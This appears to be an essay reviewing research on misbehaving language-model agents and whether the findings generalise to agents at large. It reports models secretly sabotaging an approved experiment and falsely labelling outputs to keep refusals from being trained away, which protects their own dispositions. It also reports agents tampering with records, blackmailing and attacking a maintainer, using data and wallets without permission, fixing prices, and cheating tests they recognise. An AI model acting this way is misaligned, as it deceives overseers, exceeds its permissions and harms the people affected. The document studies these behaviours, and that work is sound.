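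Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios and tested them on 14 models from six developers, though they didn't test every model on every scenario. They ran each model 20 times in each of the longer scenarios. In one, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has approved. In another, the founder of a failed company asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to him.

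In a shorter test, a model had to label whether another AI system had followed its instructions. The other system had always refused on ethical grounds. The labeling model found out that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future systems.

| Model | Secretly changed the experiment (%) | Openly changed it without permission (%) | Tampered with the records (%) | Gave a false label (%) |
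|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 65 | 40 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 35 | 65 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 50 | 85 | 14 |

No model was the worst on every measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one that regularly sabotaged the experiment in secret, but it was also the most accurate labeller. The Claude models never secretly sabotaged it and mostly left the founder's records alone, but they usually gave the false label. A reader who saw only one column would get the wrong idea of which developer's agents to trust.

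Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They again developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, and all the refusals in the labelling test came from a Claude model, on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Comparing the same model under different conditions is more reliable. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that the *false* label would train refusals away, its error rate fell from 74 per cent to 3 per cent.

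A larger set of scenarios gave similar results. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five providers in 35 workplace scenarios, running each scenario 25 times. Rates of harmful action differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero whatever the threat. Someone who knew only this result would probably not have expected Claude Sonnet 4.6's false labels. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found rates from 22 to 98 per cent, and some model families showed opposite tendencies under pressure from loyalty and from self-preservation.

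Some of the variation between studies comes from differences in measurement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that one automatic grader flagged about twice as many harmful actions as it should have. In another comparison, an 8-percentage-point gap between two training methods almost disappeared when the researchers measured both in the same session.

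### Predicting from the situation

In most of these studies, researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, looked at what agents do when nobody is trying to provoke them. Thirteen models ran competing vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations, each covering a year. Their instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6 per cent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices.

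Rates differed widely between models, but a model's success in business did not predict how often it sent such emails.

An agent's circumstances were more informative. Its odds of sending a bad email were 1.65 times as high if it had just received one, and 1.58 times as high if it was running out of stock. Li and colleagues don't claim that these associations are causal, but they fit the 2025 results, in which the presence of a threat or a goal conflict predicted a model's behavior better than its developer did.

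### What case reports can show

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved as in its scenarios. There have since been real incidents, though most aren't blackmail. Lynch and colleagues describe one that comes close, in which an agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library to make him change his mind about rejecting its contribution.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

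One well-documented case refutes the claim that agents never do such things outside a staged scenario, but we can't infer from it how often they do. To estimate that, we would also need to know how many tasks went normally and how many incidents nobody noticed, and OpenAI discovered most of its cases months late. A company that searches harder and publishes more will also appear to have worse agents.

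Incident catalogues have the same limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and tried to deceive someone. We can't conclude that 57 per cent of misbehaving agents are deceptive, because METR adds incidents as it finds them, and the most successful deceptions are the hardest to find.

Anthropic came closer to measuring a rate when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests of its models' hacking skills. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, or roughly one per 47,000 transcripts. But the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. And since the models' task was to break into computers, we can infer very little from this rate about agents with other tasks, such as booking flights.

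Case reports are also weak evidence about causes. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's agents may have learned to cheat because automatic graders rewarded successful cheating during training. This is plausible, since a grader marked some of the answers in the hospital case as correct. Confirming it would require repeating the training with better graders and checking whether the agents cheated less often.

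*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a similar question about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its present actions might shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with worse goals could reason in the same way. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

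### Two explanations of a shared behaviour

In the labelling test, Claude models gave false labels because they expected truthful ones to change future systems. This reasoning is similar to GLM-5.3's, although the models come from different developers. There are two quite different explanations for the similarity.

One explanation is that any capable agent would behave this way. An agent with lasting goals, whatever it is made of, has a reason to care about anything that might change those goals. If so, each new example supports a prediction about agents in general.

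The other explanation is that these models have similar origins. They learned from much of the same human writing, including stories and research papers about AI systems that resist retraining, and their developers then trained them in similar ways. OpenAI reports that one of its models was, by the end of reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, producing elaborate reasoning about how it might be graded. If this explanation is right, finding the behaviour in another language model provides hardly any evidence about an agent with different origins.

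Much of the evidence fits both explanations. For example, Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. We would expect this if models get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable, but also if Chinese developers had adopted American training methods or used American models' outputs.

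The clearest way to separate the explanations is to study agents that never learned from human text. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and co-authors of simple programs that set prices by trial and error, keeping track of how profitable each price had been. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Later research found that language-model agents do this too when they can see one another's prices. Since the simple programs had not learned from human text, the structure of the market is a better explanation than human writing. However, this kind of collusion weakens when the competing agents differ from one another, as real ones usually do.

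Agents that were not trained on human text also cheat for reward. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This supports Bengio's explanation, because it shows that a badly designed reward can produce such behaviour by itself.

Blackmail is harder to test this way. An agent needs to know a lot about people to realize that an executive would fear exposure, and agents currently get that knowledge from human writing. Researchers would have to test something simpler, such as whether an agent in a video game learns to disable a switch that ends the game early.

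Researchers could also train two copies of a model, leaving stories about rebellious AI out of one copy's training data. A large difference in blackmail rates would favour the second explanation. A third approach is to measure a behaviour throughout training and work out what makes it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for doing this during reinforcement learning.

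Zhang and colleagues based their scenarios on threats to things that, in theory, any sufficiently capable agent will value, such as staying switched on and having access to resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a capable model that hardly reacts to these threats, so it is a counterexample to the strongest version of the first explanation. Its low rates don't rule out a weaker version, in which capable agents react to such threats by default and Anthropic trained the tendency out. To test that version, researchers would need to examine models before developers train them to behave well.

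### Why sixteen models are not sixteen observations

Language models share origins, so they would not be independent evidence about agents even if they all behaved identically. Some developers also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation.

According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, distillation is the common explanation for how Chinese developers keep up with American companies that have far more resources, but the writer doesn't think it is the major factor.

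Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on behavioural tendencies as well as skills. In an experiment described in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on records of other models carrying out harmless tasks. Before this training, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6 per cent of tests. Afterwards it did so in 11.0 per cent if the records came from Claude and 15.5 per cent if they came from Gemini, although the tasks and instructions were the same. Blackmail stayed close to zero in both cases, so not every tendency passed from one model to the other.

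A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared origins can matter. If each pair of models has a correlation of r because of what they share, then n models are worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 16 language models count as 1.9 independent agents. A thousand would count as just under 2. Past a certain point, testing more language models tells us more about language models and almost nothing more about agents.

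Nobody knows the value of r. The wide range of blackmail rates might suggest that it is low, but we can't estimate r by comparing language models with one another, because whatever they all share is the same in every comparison. We would need agents that aren't language models, so Calvano's simple pricing programs are more useful for an argument about agents in general than another dozen chatbots would be.

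### "Language-model agent" as a historical kind

The narrower category "language-model agent" fits this evidence better. Some researchers already use "agent" in roughly this sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions, including one by Tula Masterman and co-authors that describes AI agents as "language model-powered entities". That definition excludes AlphaGo and self-driving cars.

The category looks like one of Millikan's historical kinds. It supports predictions about which behaviours are possible and which circumstances make them more likely, but not precise predictions of how often a new model will show them.

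It may also support predictions about future models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful models, and raises the possibility that this behaviour will transfer to them by default.

But developers can change a model on purpose, and some findings soon stop holding. In November 2026 the LessWrong writer peralice published a post reporting that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that someone is testing them. Claude Fable 5.2 came out within days. In a tentative follow-up, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

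Even a behaviour found across current models may be absent from later ones if developers learn of it and remove it, so old results may be least reliable for the behaviours that get the most publicity, such as blackmail. Behaviours that nobody has reported, or that developers don't know how to remove, are more likely to persist.

Predictions about an agent that isn't a language model depend on what it shares with language models. Suppose a company trained a warehouse robot entirely in simulation, using automatic graders and no human text. We could expect the robot to exploit any flaws in the graders, because agents trained with and without human text have exploited such flaws. But the 16 models' blackmail rates would give us no reason to expect the robot to threaten its supervisor.
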